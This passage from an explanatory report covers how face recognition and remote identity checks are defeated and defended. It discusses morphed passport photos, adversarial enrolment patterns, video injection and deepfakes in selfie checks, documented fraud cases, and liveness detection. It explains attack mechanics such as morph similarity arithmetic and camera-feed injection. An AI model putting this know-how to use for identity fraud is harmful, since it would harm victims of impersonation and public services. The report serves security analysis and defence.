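Only the lighted hat remained effective. Recognition of the 9 Indian and 8 Nigerian participants also improved against most disguises. Since the recordings were the same, the improvement came from the software. The figures somewhat overstate the software's performance, because the gallery contained only the 39 participants and the researchers chose the best system separately for each disguise, which an operator at a real gate could not do.

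These results show that a wearer can't rely on a test that is even a year or two old, particularly when developers are working to recognize partly covered faces. How quickly a computed pattern would lose its effect is still unclear from these results. A pattern's designer could recompute it for the new models, but people who had already bought the old one would have no warning that it had stopped working.

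When Petrelli and colleagues added four more photographs of each person to the gallery, accuracy on bare faces dropped by 20 per cent, while accuracy on disguised faces hardly changed. They suspect that more pictures leave less distance between different people, which could cause errors in very large databases. If so, some of those errors would occur with or without a disguise.

### Glasses and clothing on sale

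Shops now sell protection from face recognition to the public. PetaPixel's *These ‘Anti-Facial Recognition’ Glasses Block Surveillance Cameras* (2026) quotes one maker who calls his product "a firewall for your face". It also describes ID Guard, a lens coating from the online optician Zenni, which says the coating can help block face recognition.

These lenses block infrared light, and independent tests confirm that they affect systems that depend on it. A reporter could not unlock an iPhone while wearing ID Guard glasses, according to 404 Media's *Zenni's Anti-Facial Recognition Glasses are Eyewear for Our Paranoid Age*. In infrared photographs, the lenses blacked out the wearer's eyes. The glasses might therefore help somewhat at night, when some security cameras switch to infrared, but blacked-out eyes don't prove that a face matcher would fail.

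Ordinary cameras record visible light, which the lenses let through. 404 Media warns that a daylight photograph of the wearer would still have a good chance of producing a match. CaraComp's *Anti Facial Recognition Glasses* (2026) describes a laboratory test by the security research outlet IPVM in which all five video-based recognition systems identified a person in infrared-blocking sunglasses, as they did with ordinary sunglasses. CaraComp sells face recognition software, and its article contradicts itself on whether the glasses stopped Face ID, but the IPVM result is what the physics would predict.

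Patterned clothing usually attacks person detectors, which look for a human body in the picture. A shirt that defeats one still leaves the wearer's face visible to face recognition software, unless the system searches for faces only where it has already found a person.

For the Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review*, a reporter walked in front of a home security camera set to send an alert whenever it detected a person. Every garment from AntiAI Clothing and all four products from Yelo Pomelo prevented the alert. The clothes did not work against a second program, which tracked the position of the body. Infrared-blocking glasses from Reflectacles stopped the reporter's iPhone from recognising her but did not prevent the camera's alert. The test involved one reviewer and one camera, and the camera was detecting people rather than identifying them.

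The Italian company Cap_able sells patterned knitwear. Biometric Update's *Designers take on facial recognition with adversarial fashion* reports that NtechLab, a face recognition supplier, said its software found every face in a video that Cap_able provided. NtechLab has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because an uncovered face above a patterned jumper is not hard to detect.

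The best-known newcomer of 2026 was noRecognition, a clothing line by the security professional Bill Swearingen. *The Camouflage Hoodie* (rawveg, 2026) reports that 1,138 people had pledged $194,103 for it by 4 September. Swearingen says he ran some 31 million digital tests against eleven detection systems. He told Fast Company Middle East that he had beaten every model he tested, but that a pattern that beats one often fails against several others. He was still looking for one that works on many at once. TechSpot notes that the camera still records the wearer and that the pattern aims only to stop software from flagging a person. Someone could later take the wearer's face from the recording and search for it.

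Swearingen's figures come from his own tests. In *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, Schneier (2026) worries that most clothing of this kind is "security theater" and that people will mistakenly rely on it. He argues that even serious testing would not be conclusive, because a new version of the recognition software could undo the protection. The results of Petrelli and colleagues support this argument.

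### Police systems and recorded crimes

None of these studies or product tests involved a working police system, and none reports a crime in which someone wore a computed pattern. The closest to police use were the tests on commercial cameras by Leonenkova and colleagues and by Ma and colleagues. Criminals have worn lifelike masks in documented robberies, but those masks fooled witnesses and needed no computation.

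The lack of a police test is weak evidence about how well a pattern would perform in one. Petrelli and colleagues note that public reports on real uses of commercial systems are very rare, and a police force or supplier that discovered a weakness would have little reason to publish it.

The lack of a recorded crime is also hard to interpret, because a successful computed pattern could go unnoticed. Someone who dodges a live camera sets off no alarm. If police later search with an image of that person and find nothing useful, they may blame a blurred picture or assume the person was never in the gallery. Police learned about the Ohio robber's mask only because his girlfriend came forward.

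There is still some reason to think such crimes are uncommon. Face paint, forehead patches and brightly coloured masks are conspicuous, so an officer watching the footage would probably notice them, and a court case against a suspect caught with one would be unusual. Criminals can also hide their faces with a hood or an ordinary scarf, which doesn't require a model or a printer.

Police already run the kind of trial that could show whether the patterns work outside the laboratory. Petrelli and colleagues cite a 2022 British test in which live face recognition identified 89 per cent of a known group of people on London streets. A force could repeat the test with some volunteers bare-faced, some in plain masks and some wearing computed patterns, and publish the share recognised in each group.

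## Blended photographs in passports and face databases

An official has to accept a blended passport photograph only once, whereas a patterned mask has to fool the software at every camera and may stop working after the next update. Once the passport is issued, every gate compares the traveller's bare face with a picture that already resembles it, and many countries issue passports that last ten years.

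### One passport for two people

*The Magic Passport* (Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni, 2014) introduced the idea with a story about a wanted man who sees an advertisement for cheap flights. The police would arrest him if he used his own passport, so he calls a friend.

In Frontex's *International Conference on Biometrics for Borders* (2020), a record of talks hosted by the EU's border agency, Ferrara explains how a wanted man could use a friend's passport. The friend, who has no criminal record, applies in his own name but submits a morph of the two men's faces. The official sees a reasonable likeness and issues a genuine passport, so a later check for forgery finds nothing wrong. The wanted man takes the passport to an automated gate, which compares his face with the photograph on the chip.

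The blend must look enough like the friend for the official to accept it, and enough like the wanted man for him to pass the face check at the gate. According to the University of Bologna's *Face Morphing* page, Ferrara's group was the first to show, in 2014, that face recognition systems are very vulnerable to this attack.

A simplified example shows how one picture can match two people. Suppose a network's embeddings have only two entries, with the friend at (1, 0) and the wanted man at (0, 1). Their cosine similarity is 0, so a system with a threshold of 0.5 would not confuse them. If the morph's embedding falls halfway between theirs, at (0.5, 0.5), its similarity to each is 1/√2, or about 0.71, and the system would match it to both men.

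If two people's embeddings have a similarity of c, each person scores √((1 + c)/2) against the point halfway between them. For two people who look somewhat alike, with c = 0.3, each scores about 0.81. An accomplice who resembles the traveller therefore makes the blended photograph more likely to pass at the gate as well as at the passport office.

At the gate, however, the camera takes a new picture, which never matches an old one perfectly. Suppose the wanted man's new picture scores 0.73 against his old one, the average that Zolfi and colleagues found for ordinary photographs, and the differences between the two are unrelated to his friend's face. His score against the morph then falls to 0.73 × 0.71, or about 0.52, which is still enough to pass. An operator could raise the threshold to 0.6, but some honest travellers with old photographs would then fail too. Real networks don't place a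 morph exactly halfway between two people, so these scores only illustrate the principle.

More accurate matchers haven't solved the problem. In May 2026 Mei Ngan of NIST presented results for five leading developers, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*. Their software missed far fewer genuine matches than it had seven years earlier, but its resistance to morphs had improved little, if at all. This is probably because good matchers tolerate small differences between pictures, which is also why they accept copied faces. Ngan said that if the software could tell twins apart, the morphing problem might "naturally go away".

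### From art projects to smuggling

Artists had tried this before the Bologna group published. In 2010, twelve members of the Czech group Ztohoven blended their identity photographs and lived as one another, according to Vice's *German Art Activists Get Passport Using Digitally Altered Photo of Two Women*. The group's spokesman said the authorities eventually dropped the case because the law was ambiguous. The state needed eight years to cancel a marriage from the project.

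In 2018 a member of the German collective Peng! applied for a passport at a Berlin office with a photograph that was half her own face and half that of Federica Mogherini, then the EU's foreign policy chief. She received a genuine passport and said the officials never mentioned fraud. The interior ministry told Vice that this was a one-off and not a "systematic manipulation of photos". The stunt tested only the passport office. In a statement quoted by Machine Vision UiB, the collective claimed only that the two women could "theoretically" travel on the same passport.

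Smugglers were soon selling the method. Biometric Update's *Bias and morphing remain challenges in face biometrics, but measures are improving* (2022) summarises a talk by Matjaž Torkar of Slovenia's interior ministry, who described cases that apparently began in 2020. Several passengers on one flight had passed through automated gates with morphed passports when a Polish border guard caught one of them. The travellers wanted to claim refugee status in Canada and had paid between €15,000 and €30,000.

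Slovenian police reported more than 40 cases in the year to September 2021, according to *Border Control meeting Morphing Attacks* (Busch, 2023). Busch, a biometrics professor at NTNU, describes a professional service that took Albanian citizens to Canada via Vienna and Warsaw.

In written answers published by NIST (2022), Torkar explained that a crime group started with its clients and looked for a Slovenian citizen who resembled each one. Investigators obtained two of the passports and matched the fingerprints stored on the chips to a Slovenian suspect, which helped to prosecute him as the real owner. A border officer could have exposed the traveller by checking the same fingerprints.

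### How common are morphs?

Estimates of the number of cases vary enormously. At the 2019 Frontex conference, Uwe Seidel of the German federal police knew of five to ten at borders and thought this understated the problem. In a later survey of 20 agencies in 19 countries, about half had never found a morph and the others had found one to five, according to Biometric Update's *iMARS workshop reveals progress and incident growth in face image morphing*. Yet Science Norway's *Manipulated photos enable two people to use the same passport* reports that European border inspectors have discovered over 1,000 morphed passports.

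The survey implies at most about 50 cases among the agencies that answered, barely more than Slovenia reported in one year, so it can't be a count for Europe. Science Norway doesn't explain where its figure comes from. All of these numbers also leave out travellers who weren't caught. Ngan and Grother (2025), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, write that nobody knows how common morphs are, and that the known cases were found through traditional border and immigration work rather than detection software.

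People are also unreliable at spotting morphs. Rebecca Heyer of Australia's defence science department told the Frontex conference about a test with 108 participants, 42 of them likely experts from law enforcement agencies. Participants called a morph of two people on an identity card fake exactly as often as they called a real face fake. The experts were no better than the novices at spotting morphs, although they mistook fewer real faces for fakes. Participants saw only the picture, whereas a border guard also sees the traveller, which may be how the Polish guard succeeded.

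### Detectors with one picture and with two

A single-image detector examines only the suspect photograph, which may be all a passport office has. It looks for traces of blending, such as faults around the iris and nostrils or inconsistent skin texture. It can also use the faint noise that every camera leaves in its pictures. Busch told Science Norway that a normal photograph has one noise pattern, while a morph has a mixture of two.

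These traces depend on the software that made the morph. Ngan and Grother report that single-image detectors work well on morphs from a program they were trained on, but often very poorly on unfamiliar kinds. Finnish police had experimented with a registry of 500,000 photographs by 2019, and Kari Kanto of Finland's police board said they had found no universal sign of morphing. Printing and scanning a photograph makes detection harder still, because it erases most of the small traces.

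A differential detector compares the suspect photograph with a trusted one, such as one just taken at a border gate. It relies mostly on differences in identity between the two faces, so it depends less on how someone made the morph. Ngan and Grother found its accuracy more consistent across morphing methods, including some that NIST had kept secret from developers.

In May 2026, Ngan gave the example of a leading differential detector that caught about 72 per cent of morphs while wrongly flagging one in 100 genuine photographs. The ranking on NIST's *FATE MORPH* page uses a stricter setting of three false alarms per 1,000 genuine photographs, at which the same detector would miss more morphs. There is no comparable single figure for single-image detectors because their results depend so heavily on whether they have been exposed to that type of morph before.

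This is still a large improvement on 2019, when the Frontex conference concluded that no available detector was close to usable. Seidel asked the audience there what false alarm rate a border could accept. Answers ranged from 0.1 to 10 per cent, but most people wanted a rate below 2 per cent, which the detector in Ngan's example now achieves.

Frontex expected more than 600 million legal crossings of the EU's external border in 2019. A detector that gave one false alarm per 100 crossings would have wrongly flagged about six million honest travellers. If one traveller in 100,000 had carried a morph, the detector would have caught about 4,300 of the 6,000 morphs, and only about one alarm in 1,400 would have been correct. Ngan therefore suggests running the best detectors behind the scenes at first and investigating the flagged cases afterwards.

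Ageing is the main obstacle to detecting morphs much more reliably. Ferrara pointed out in 2019 that a face can change more in ten years than morphing changes it. The Finnish police also tried "demorphing", which uses the live picture to recover the other person's face from the morph, but ordinary differences in age and picture quality caused so many false alerts that the police judged it unworkable. NIST has since added a test of demorphing to its programme.

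### What to do after an alarm

Ngan and Grother advise setting a detector's threshold according to the risk and the number of staff available. A passport agency that receives 10,000 applications a day and can investigate 50 of them would need a false alarm rate of about 0.5 per cent or lower. A service that enrols people remotely could accept more false alarms and send the flagged applicants to an office, provided everyone can reach one.

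Morph detection is harder to use at passport gates, because the detector's false alarms add to the matcher's own errors. Ngan and Grother suggest that an agency might loosen the matcher slightly to keep queues down, or skip morph detection for passports from countries that take the photographs themselves. A looser matcher would admit more ordinary impostors, though, so the agency could reduce a rare fraud while making a simpler one easier.

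When a differential detector raises an alarm at a border, the guidance recommends sending the traveller to a second inspection, where an officer takes a new, high-quality photograph. The officer can then compare three scores:

- the passport photograph against the first border picture
- the passport photograph against the new picture
- the two border pictures against each other

The two pictures taken that day should match best. If the passport is fairly recent but its photograph scores far below the usual range for one person, even against the good new picture, the photograph may be a morph. With a ten-year-old passport, the score could be that low because the person has aged. Scars, moles and ears can provide further evidence, as can fingerprints or an iris image stored in the passport.

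A passport office has no live picture of the applicant, but it may have a database of photographs. Ngan and Grother recommend comparing a renewal photograph with the applicant's earlier ones and searching it against everyone else's. A search with a genuine photograph should return the applicant's older pictures with very high scores. A search with a morph may return two different people, or one person with a lower score than usual.

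Such searches need a lot of checking. The Dutch vehicle authority looked for duplicates among about 12 million people with driving licences, as project manager Gert Jan de Nijs described at the Frontex conference. After it filtered out likely twins, about 1,800 people remained, and the explanations found so far included lookalikes, more twins and clerical errors. Searches can also uncover simpler frauds. Passport Canada used face recognition to find people who held more than one passport with the same picture, according to CTV News. The police traced 13 fraudulent applications, eight of which had produced passports, to a scheme that bought drug users' identity papers.

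### Who takes the photograph

Ngan and Grother consider keeping morphs out of the system one of the most effective defences. The safest method is for an official to take the photograph, or at least to watch while a machine takes it, so that the applicant never handles the image. Busch said in 2019 that researchers had recommended this to all European countries by 2014, but that very few had started. Seidel thought the wording of a new EU regulation on identity cards, that countries "could consider" this method, was too weak.

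Germany was far from that standard. It had about 5,300 offices taking applications for passports and identity cards, and 97.3 per cent of the enrolment offices scanned a print that the applicant had brought from a photographer. A dishonest applicant could swap the print for a blended one on the way, and scanning it would remove much of the evidence of blending.

In June 2020 the German cabinet backed a law to close this gap, according to Malay Mail (2020). Applicants would have their picture taken at the passport office or by a photographer who sends it to the authorities over a secure connection. The German Federal Government's *Effectively preventing manipulation* gives face morphing as a reason for the change. Photographers keep their business, but applicants no longer handle the picture. The authorities still have to trust the photographer, and Ngan and Grother advise training and vetting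 anyone who does this work.

Many other countries still let applicants supply their own photographs, on paper or as a file. Australia even lets people apply for one type of travel permit through an app on their own phone. In *Operational Experiences with Biometric Attack Detection*, Jason Prince of the country's home affairs department showed a series of suspicious applications in which the middle of each traveller's face appeared to be set in the head of the same man in a yellow shirt. Prince suspected morphing but could not confirm it. The aim may have been to pass the app's quality checks rather than to let two people share a permit.

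A photograph taken by an official proves that the face belongs to one living person, but not that the person has given the right name. Between 2013 and 2022, Bosnian authorities issued genuine passports to criminals who used stolen identities and their own, unaltered photographs, according to CIN's *International Killers Armed with Bosnian Passports*. At least 60 members of four crime clans travelled on these passports, as did people from other gangs. CIN's *Identity Theft in Bosnia and Herzegovina* describes footage of impostors applying in person at police stations. A morph detector would not have flagged these photographs, because each showed only the applicant. The people whose identities were stolen have since had trouble at borders.

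Corrupt staff can defeat any of these controls. Transparency International's *The ‘Double’ Affair* (2021) lists interior ministry employees among those allegedly involved in a 2021 North Macedonian case about false passports for criminals.

New rules also do not remove photographs already in circulation. Busch warned in 2019 that border agencies would still need detectors after countries switched to live capture. Where passports last ten years, a morph accepted on the last day of the old system can remain in use for a decade.

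### One record for several people

Building access systems have a similar weakness at enrolment. In 2024, *UniID*, by Wu, Cheng and colleagues, showed that an insider could create a single face record that matches several people, without blending any photographs. The insider wears a computed pattern only during registration. The pattern moves the stored embedding towards those of his accomplices, so that he and they can later open the door with bare faces.

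In one digital example, the system's threshold was 0.24. The table compares scores against the insider's ordinary record with scores against the record made with the pattern.

| Face at the door | Ordinary record | Record with pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Insider, first picture | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Insider, second picture | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| First accomplice | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Second accomplice | 0.18 | 0.31 |

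The insider's score falls by about 0.1 but still passes easily, while both accomplices' scores rise from below the threshold to above it. The second accomplice passes only narrowly. He would have failed at the threshold of 0.38 that Zolfi and colleagues used in their corridor test, although the two studies used different versions of ArcFace.

The attack's success depended heavily on the choice of accomplices. With accomplices chosen at random, it worked for 22.2 per cent of pairs and 3.3 per cent of groups of three. When Wu and colleagues picked people whose embeddings were close to the insider's and to each other's, it worked for 87.1 per cent of pairs and 69.4 per cent of groups of three, averaged over six models to which they had full access. With ten accomplices, the success rate was 11.3 per cent. The best result without access to the model was 79 per cent, for an insider and two accomplices.

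Better models gave some protection against this attack, but they have not done so against morphs. With four accomplices, the attack succeeded in 82 to 88 per cent of attempts on two small models trained on a modest collection of faces, but in only 13 to 28 per cent on two larger models trained on more data. A morph actually resembles both people, so it doesn't depend on a model's mistakes as the pattern does.

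The attack also depends on careless enrolment, and Wu and colleagues assume that nobody examines an uploaded photograph or that no guard is paying attention when the insider registers on the spot. They recommend checking for adversarial patterns at enrolment as well as at the door, and combining several recognition models. An attendant who looks at the person being photographed would probably notice the pattern without software.

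## Fooling the selfie checks of government services

Many government services now let people prove their identity from home, for example to claim a pension or register a company. Applicants take the pictures on their own phones, and no official meets them. Fraudsters have passed such checks with moving images made from other people's photographs.

### From the document to the match

A remote identity check usually has four steps. The applicant photographs an identity document, and software reads the document and checks it for signs of forgery. The applicant then takes a selfie or a short video. A liveness test, a form of presentation attack detection, estimates whether a living person was in front of the camera. Finally, a matcher compares the selfie with a reference photograph of the person the applicant claims to be.

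An active liveness test requires the applicant to do something, such as blink or turn their head. A passive test analyses the picture without requiring any movement. Serpro, the Brazilian government's IT company, offers a passive test and has described it as easier to use and safer against deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered images of real people.

The photograph that a service compares with the selfie determines what a fraudster has to fake. If the service uses only the portrait on the scanned document, a fraudster can forge a document with the victim's name and his own portrait, and his real face will pass both the liveness test and the match. If the service instead uses the victim's photograph from a government database, the forged portrait is useless and the fraudster has to fake the victim's face.

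### A camera in the applicant's hands

Unlike a passport gate, a remote check has no trusted camera and no guard to notice a mask or a second screen. The applicant controls the phone and the room. The service receives only a stream of data and must determine whether it even came from a camera.

A fake shown to the camera may leave visible traces, such as the edge of a mask or the glare of a screen. An injection attack bypasses the camera, so a detector trained to spot masks and screens may miss it.

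Injected video need not be a deepfake. CyberSec24's *Deepfake ID Checks Surge as Driver’s Licenses Are Targeted* (2026) describes criminals replaying genuine photographs and videos stolen from their victims, as well as using software that imitates a camera or a whole phone. A stolen recording of a real face contains no traces of AI generation, so the service has to detect that it is old or did not come from the phone's camera. Unpredictable instructions help because an old recording is unlikely to show the right movements. They help less against software that changes a fraudster's face during a live call, since the fraudster can follow any instruction.

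A fraudster at home can also try repeatedly. If each attempt had a 7 per cent chance of success, the maximum under NIST's guidelines, and the attempts were independent, ten of them would give a 52 per cent chance of at least one success. A service can limit the number of attempts, but this also locks out honest people with poor cameras, and a fraudster with many stolen identities can switch to another.

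Computed patterns may work on phones too. Lan (兰, 2021), in *“人脸识别破解术”成黑产业,护“脸”亟须查缺补漏*, reports a demonstration by RealAI, a company that grew out of Tsinghua University's AI institute. Its researchers used a single photograph of a victim to design special glasses. They said the glasses unlocked 19 smartphones in 15 minutes and fooled more than ten financial and government apps. That would be a better result than most tests of computed patterns against real products, but Lan does not name the apps or report how many attempts failed. A RealAI product manager told Lan that attackers were still mainly using fake faces to defeat liveness tests, and that computed patterns were a growing threat.

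### The Shanghai invoice fraud

In 2021 prosecutors in Shanghai's Hongkou district described a group that had used faked faces to register shell companies and issue false tax invoices through them. Chinese authorities use invoices to track payments between businesses, and a company that buys a false one can claim an expense it never had.

One suspect explained the method to Lan. The group bought high-resolution portraits and identity details, then turned the portraits into videos of people nodding, shaking their heads, blinking and opening their mouths. When the government platform required a live picture, a modified phone supplied the video without switching on its camera. This was an injection attack, and the movements were typical of those an active liveness test requires. The group also defeated the face check of a widely used app for managing electronic business licences, and could then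 use the shell companies' licences.

The false invoices had a total value of more than 500 million yuan, or US$76.2 million, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*. The state lost less than this, because a buyer who claims a false cost avoids only the tax on it. The total doesn't show how many people's faces the group used. Some of these people may have become, on paper, the owners of companies that existed only to commit tax fraud.

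The South China Morning Post names the two people prosecuted as Wu and Zhou and reports that they had been operating since 2018. Zhu's *Fraudulent use of people's personal identification in Hongkou* reports that a court jailed two people and fined them up to 70,000 yuan. Yuan's (袁, 2021) *虹口检察院通报侵犯公民个人信息犯罪新类型案件* reports that the conviction was for infringing citizens' personal information. Yuan describes the face case as an offshoot of the larger invoice case, so these penalties may not cover everyone who issued or sold the invoices.

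### Operation Face Off

Brazilians use one Gov.br account to access the federal government's digital services. Serpro's *Gov.br atinge nível inédito de proteção para usuários* reports 166 million active users, of whom 67.55 million had gold accounts, the highest security level. A gold account gives access to all 4,500 services, so a fraudster who takes one over can do far more than misuse a single benefit.

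On 13 May 2025 the Federal Police launched Operation Face Off against a group suspected of hijacking these accounts. *Fraudes no Gov.br são mais uma crise para o governo Lula* (Cavalcante, 2025) and Brownpipe's summary of the police statement both report that officers served five temporary arrest warrants and 16 search warrants in nine states. The police said the suspects had simulated other people's facial features and gained full control of their accounts. The suspects could be charged with aggravated intrusion into a computer device and criminal association.

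That description could fit a mask held in front of a phone or a video substituted for the camera feed. Souza Júnior (2025) is more specific in *O novo estágio da criminalidade cibernética no Brasil*, writing that the group used deepfakes, simulated videos and hyper-realistic masks to enter about 3,000 accounts. He writes that it went through the central bank to claim leftover money held for dead people, and took out loans in the names of living people through Meu INSS, the social security app.

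Souza Júnior, a security consultant, doesn't say in his opinion article where these details come from. A month later, another consultant repeated the figure of 3,000 in Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2025), but he may have relied on the same reports. If the figure is right, the group entered about one in every 55,000 active accounts. None of these sources gives a total loss. They date from May and June 2025, when there had been only arrests and searches, so they don't cover the outcome in court.

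Better face matching would not stop the claims on dead people's money, because a government database can hold a good photograph of someone who has died, and a good copy of that face will match it. The service also has to check the identity against death records. This fraud may take longer to discover than an unexpected loan, because a dead victim can't report it.

### Masks at the time clock

Face recognition systems that record employees' attendance have a different weakness, because the person being impersonated may be helping. A worker who wants a colleague to clock in for him can supply an excellent picture of his face and has no reason to complain afterwards. The employer then pays him for hours he didn't work.

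ID Tech Wire's *Printed Face Masks Can Bypass Weak Attendance Face Recognition, Report Says* (2025) describes printed masks fooling a face recognition system that records attendance. It calls this a "reported demonstration" and gives no place, number of people, loss or court case, so it is weak evidence that workers are doing this. The claim is still plausible because printed faces scored so well in the T-shirt tests. ID Tech Wire adds that oversight of attendance systems is often limited, and that weak or missing checks for fakes raise the risk of impersonation wherever people log in with their faces.

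Employees who clock in through their employer's phone app don't need a mask to fool its face check. A manager at an unnamed network security company told Lan that some employees paid hackers to defeat it. This claim also comes without a specific example or any figures, and its source works in the security business.

### Arrests in 2026

In August 2026 Spain's national police arrested a man over 38 alleged attempts to impersonate 30 people, according to SC Media's *Cybercriminal caught after face-changing software glitch exposes identity* (2026). The target was a private company authorised to issue digital certificates, which people in Spain and other EU countries use to log in and sign documents with legal force. Anyone who obtains a certificate in a victim's name can use it without faking the victim's face again.

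The man allegedly used forged documents, altered photographs and software that changed his face during live video checks. The software failed briefly, and the camera recorded his real face. SC Media does not report how many attempts had succeeded before that.

He made only about 1.3 attempts per victim, so a limit on repeated attempts under one name would have done little to stop him. A limit per phone number might not have worked either, because police linked him to more than 320 phone lines, many registered under stolen identities.

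Injection also lets criminals work on a scale that would be impractical with physical masks, since each victim would need a separate mask. Police in Jiaozhou, in eastern China, broke up a group that allegedly registered and sold more than 80,000 accounts, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Netizens Face Escalating Cyber Threats as Fraudsters Deploy AI Face-Swapping* (2026). Much as in the Shanghai case, the group bought photographs, animated them to blink and move, and fed the videos into the identity checks of social media and video apps. The apps belong to private companies, but the state requires them to verify users' real names.

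RedeTV!'s *Golpe do 'falso brinde'* (2026) reports that Brazil's Federal Police served warrants in October 2026 over a "fake gift" fraud involving facial biometrics, after finding four unauthorised vehicle loans. Fraudsters can also trick people into providing real selfies. Jornal Empresas & Negócios describes a telecoms employee in Santa Catarina who pretended to sell phone lines so that he could collect customers' selfies and documents. His group used them to open bank accounts and take out loans, and at least 50 people lost money. The newspaper also reports a warning from Brazil's banking federation about callers who pose as bank or social security staff and ask for a "confirmation selfie". If a fraudster persuades a victim to complete the live check, the face and the camera are both genuine, so a detector for fakes cannot help.

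### Attempts, detections and successes

The official figures from these cases measure different things, and none gives the share of fake faces that got through. The Spanish police counted attempts, while the Jiaozhou figure is for accounts that the group registered and sold. Yuan reported in October 2021 that Hongkou's prosecutors had charged 80 people in 38 personal information cases since 2019, but that total includes ordinary sales of stolen data.

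Attempts can greatly outnumber successes. In October 2024, police in Brazil's Federal District acted against a group that had made more than 550 attempts to enter customers' bank accounts using leaked data and deepfakes. Jornal Empresas & Negócios reports that the banks' internal audits stopped most of the fraud. It also cites the credit company Serasa Experian's figure of 1.24 million fraud attempts in Brazil in January 2025, but that includes fraud of every kind.

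Companies that sell identity checks publish more dramatic numbers. CyberSec24 reports that one of them, Entrust, found a 165 per cent rise in deepfake detections in a year. A count of detections depends on how many attacks occur, what share the software catches and how many customers' checks the company handles. It can also include honest users who were wrongly flagged.

The table shows two invented situations that would both produce a 165 per cent rise.

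| Situation | Attacks | Share caught | Detections | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10,000 | 30% | 3,000 | 7,000 |
| Second year, better detector | 10,000 | 79.5% | 7,950 | 2,050 |
| Second year, more attacks | 26,500 | 30% | 7,950 | 18,550 |

Fraud falls by 71 per cent with the better detector but more than doubles if the number of attacks rises instead. The company would report the same growth in detections either way. It earns money from customers who worry about deepfakes, so it has a reason to publicise that growth without the other columns. The court and police cases show that the threat is real, but a vendor's percentage growth in detections doesn't measure how fast the threat is growing.

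Vendors may define "deepfake" differently. In *Beyond 'deepfake'*, Singal (2026) reports that the identity company Persona and researchers at the University at Buffalo have proposed common terms for selfie fraud. Shared terms would make the counts easier to compare if companies also published how many checks they had carried out.

Tests with a known number of attacks avoid part of this problem, because the testers can count the misses. Kimery (2026), in *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*, reports that the US Department of Homeland Security is extending its own tests of remote identity checks to deepfakes and AI-made identity documents. Such tests can measure how well products detect fakes, but not how often criminals attack them.

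### Stronger checks and the people they shut out

Brazil tightened the rules for Gov.br in December 2025. Under the Diário Oficial da União's *Portaria nº 10.863, de 4 de dezembro de 2025* (2025), users of silver and gold accounts need more than one factor to log in, such as a code in addition to a password. Agencies must set each service's required account level according to its risks, and the platform must keep checking that accounts meet their level's security requirements. The order does not mention Face Off, so it may not be a response to it.

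A second factor makes a stolen or copied face less useful, but only if a fraudster can't replace that factor by passing another face check. Continuous monitoring may catch some of the fraud that gets through, as the audits did at the Brazilian banks.

The United States is also relying less on pictures. Kimery (2026) reports in *Login.gov adds mobile driver's licenses as AI fraud reshapes federal identity proofing* that Login.gov, the shared login service for federal agencies, has added mobile driver's licences, and that the agency running it is expanding its cryptographic, biometric and device-based defences. A mobile licence carries a digital signature from the issuing state, which a fraudster can't forge by making a better picture. However, if a state puts the licence on a phone after a selfie check, a fraudster can attack that check instead.

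The security experts Lan interviewed wanted phone makers to stop other software from replacing the camera's signal, and wanted services to reject simulated phones. Both measures address injection directly, but an honest applicant could fail because of his phone, particularly if it is too old to have the protection.

Every additional test rejects some genuine users. Serpro has claimed an accuracy of 99.9 per cent for its face matching service, which made about 400,000 comparisons a day. That would still mean about 400 errors a day, and the accuracy figure does not separate genuine users rejected from impostors accepted. A liveness test that wrongly rejected 1 per cent of genuine users would turn away up to 4,000 people a day if it were added to every comparison.

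Many people wrongly rejected by a selfie check could pass on a second attempt in better light. Those who keep failing need another way to prove their identity, especially when the service pays for food or rent. In November 2025 Brazil made biometric registration compulsory for federal social security benefits. The order, *Portaria Conjunta MGI/MDS/MPS nº 76, de 19 de novembro de 2025* (2025), from the Ministério da Gestão e da Inovação em Serviços Públicos, allows exemptions where the state has not provided the means to register. According to Oliveira and Liima (2025), the government promised to introduce the requirement gradually, without automatically blocking benefits or making people visit an office immediately.

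Face checks were already shutting some people out for a reason unrelated to the software's accuracy. MPF's *Recomendação nº 10/2026* (2026), from Brazil's federal prosecutors, concerns foreign residents who could not unlock their social security benefits to take out loans repaid from those benefits. The unlocking step accepted only a face match against the electoral court's database. Foreigners generally cannot vote in Brazil, so most of them have no photograph in that database.

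The check protects against the kind of loan fraud that Souza Júnior described in the Face Off case, but it also stopped genuine borrowers. The prosecutors wrote that thousands of foreign residents faced blocked or suspended payments, applications or proof-of-life checks, which confirm that a beneficiary is still alive. These residents need a check against another official photograph, such as one from their immigration records, or an official who can examine their documents, because a more accurate matcher would not help them.

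## How masks and fakes are detected, and how detectors are tested

Passport gates and selfie checks use presentation attack detection (PAD) to reject masks, photographs and screens. Detectors rely on ordinary camera images, special sensors or neural networks, and each kind misses some attacks that another would catch.

### Texture and movement

The cheapest detectors analyse the picture the camera has already taken. Printed paper carries dots of pigment, a screen reflects light, and mask material differs from skin in its fine texture. Ramachandra and Busch describe local binary patterns, the most widely used method of measuring these differences. The software compares each pixel with its eight neighbours and writes 1 for a neighbour that is at least as bright and 0 for a darker one. If a pixel has a brightness of 100 and its neighbours, read clockwise, have 120, 110, 90, 80, 95, 130, 140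 and 70, its code is 11000110. The software counts how often each code occurs, then compares the counts with those of known genuine and fake faces.

This works on many prints, screens and rigid masks. But the fine texture of a picture also depends on the camera, which is probably why the texture detectors tested on silicone masks did much worse with pictures from an unfamiliar phone.

Other detectors use movement. A blink detector measures how far each part of the image shifts between video frames and checks for a burst of movement around the eyes. It catches a still photograph but misses a video of the victim blinking, or a mask with openings for the wearer's own eyes. In a challenge-response test, the user has to perform an action, such as following a moving point with their eyes. In 2017 Ramachandra and Busch judged that blink and challenge tests required a lot of cooperation from users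 and mainly stopped simple photo attacks.

A stiff mask also moves differently from skin. *Learning Knowledge-based Prompts for Robust 3D Mask Presentation Attack Detection* (2025) describes a neural network that measures small movements within and between frames, which helped it detect masks when the mask material, camera or surroundings were new.

### The pulse in a face

Each heartbeat slightly changes the colour of the skin, and an ordinary video camera can record the change. Software measures the average colour of parts of the face in every frame and looks for a regular rhythm. At 30 frames per second, a pulse of 72 beats per minute repeats every 25 frames.

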